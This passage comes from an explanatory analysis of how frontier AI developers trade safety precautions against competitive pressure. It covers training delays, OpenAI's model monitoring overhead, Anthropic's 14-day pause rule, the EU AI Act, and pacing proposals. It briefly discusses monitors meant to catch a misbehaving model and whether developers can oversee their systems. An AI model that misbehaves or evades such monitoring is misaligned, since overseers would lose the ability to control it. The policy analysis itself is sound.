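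Nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have begun. Tech Trenches accepts that there probably was a delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The reason for the delay is harder to verify. A company about to sell shares has a strong interest in avoiding a theft or an accident, and it may also want to look responsible. Either motive could disappear after the sale, and the delay would then be a poor guide to what Anthropic does next.

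During the delay, Anthropic launched new models on September 22 and November 9, and Rojas notes that the delay did not affect the models already on sale. The company slowed its progress toward the next generation while continuing to compete for customers. This would be a strange choice if it thought a decisive milestone was only months away. It makes more sense if the company expects the race to continue for some time, or if current sales matter so much that it would rather delay a model customers have not yet seen.

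Anthropic has delayed launches too. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Firms in Choi and colleagues' model would be more willing to wait if an early launch brought little lasting advantage. But a powerful hacking tool exposes its developer to unusually large liability, which would also make the developer more willing to wait.

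Responsible practices may also help a developer recruit, which is a reason for restraint that all of the formal models omit. Amodei says that many people chose to work at Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks new recruits to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies often then take an interest in the same practice. If skilled researchers are scarce enough, a developer that spends on safety might not fall behind. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as to be responsible, so its net effect could be harmful.

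### How much the precautions cost

Developers publish almost nothing about their security budgets. The frameworks describe controls but not their cost, and the delays were for security, alignment and testing together. Outsiders therefore cannot check directly whether a closer race or a bigger prize makes a company spend a larger share of its budget on security.

One exception is OpenAI's new monitoring of its models, which adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If all of OpenAI's research carried this overhead, the company would need 1.2 times as many chips to do the same work. If its supply doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it would have enough chips for that work about seven weeks later than it would without the monitoring. By this rough calculation, the monitoring sets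 OpenAI back by about as much time as Anthropic's delay. But the setback happens only once, and the monitoring serves both safety and security, since a monitor that catches a misbehaving model may also catch one that an intruder is using.

Some precautions slow a developer down more as AI gets better at research. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt, though Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. By waiting, Anthropic gives up two weeks of progress at the old pace if the new model would double the speed of research, and 18 weeks if it would make research ten times as fast. A developer that loses little by keeping such a rule today could therefore be very tempted to break it near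 the milestone.

### Voluntary steps and common rules

Everything described so far was a company's own decision. OpenAI's leadership can make the final decision on a release without involving its safety advisers. Frontier Risk criticizes Google's framework for relying on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks that other developers create, its board and an independent trust must approve, but both are part of Anthropic's own governance.

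The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty, and in Gan's model it would not slow the race. But its audits could help provide the information companies need to carry out conditional promises. Anthropic can match its rivals' precautions only if it knows what they are, and it would learn more from a reliable audit than from a press release.

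The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, legally requires developers to guard against theft of general-purpose models with systemic risk. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the Act's code of practice and a California transparency law. The framework includes cybersecurity protection for models that the Act covers. Unlike the company's separate voluntary framework, it depends on legal thresholds for computing power.

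It is unknown whether the Act has made developers spend more on security. OpenAI says its voluntary practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. If so, the law may matter most for less careful companies, and it would help more careful ones by raising the minimum standard they are tempted to drop to.

AI developers have been asking for stricter common rules. When Amodei first proposed pacing in September, the heads of several rival companies supported the idea, which required no sacrifice from them. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes his November essay, which is more specific, as the second part of that proposal. According to Tech Trenches, he wants Congress to make every leading American developer wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next one. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic waits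 voluntarily.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI wants to limit how far AI can surpass human intelligence, and to raise the limits as safety improves. Developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI cited its September pause as an example of putting safety first even though doing so hurt its competitive position.

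Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect this of firms in a race that they would all like to slow. A company that waits 14 days alone and asks for 90 days for everyone is behaving consistently, because a delay sets it back less when its rivals delay too. The same requests would suit established companies that wanted to burden newcomers, or that expected Congress to do nothing and wanted good publicity. OpenAI says it does not want shared rules to create a monopoly.

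An American rule would not bind Chinese developers, which Amodei thinks are usually no more than 6 to 12 months behind. If research nearly stopped during a wait of 60 to 90 days, American developers could lose between a sixth and a half of that lead, although they could still work with their older models. OpenAI's thresholds would also need a measure of intelligence that every company accepted. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. But perplexity does not show whether people can control a model, so OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can monitor what their systems are doing.
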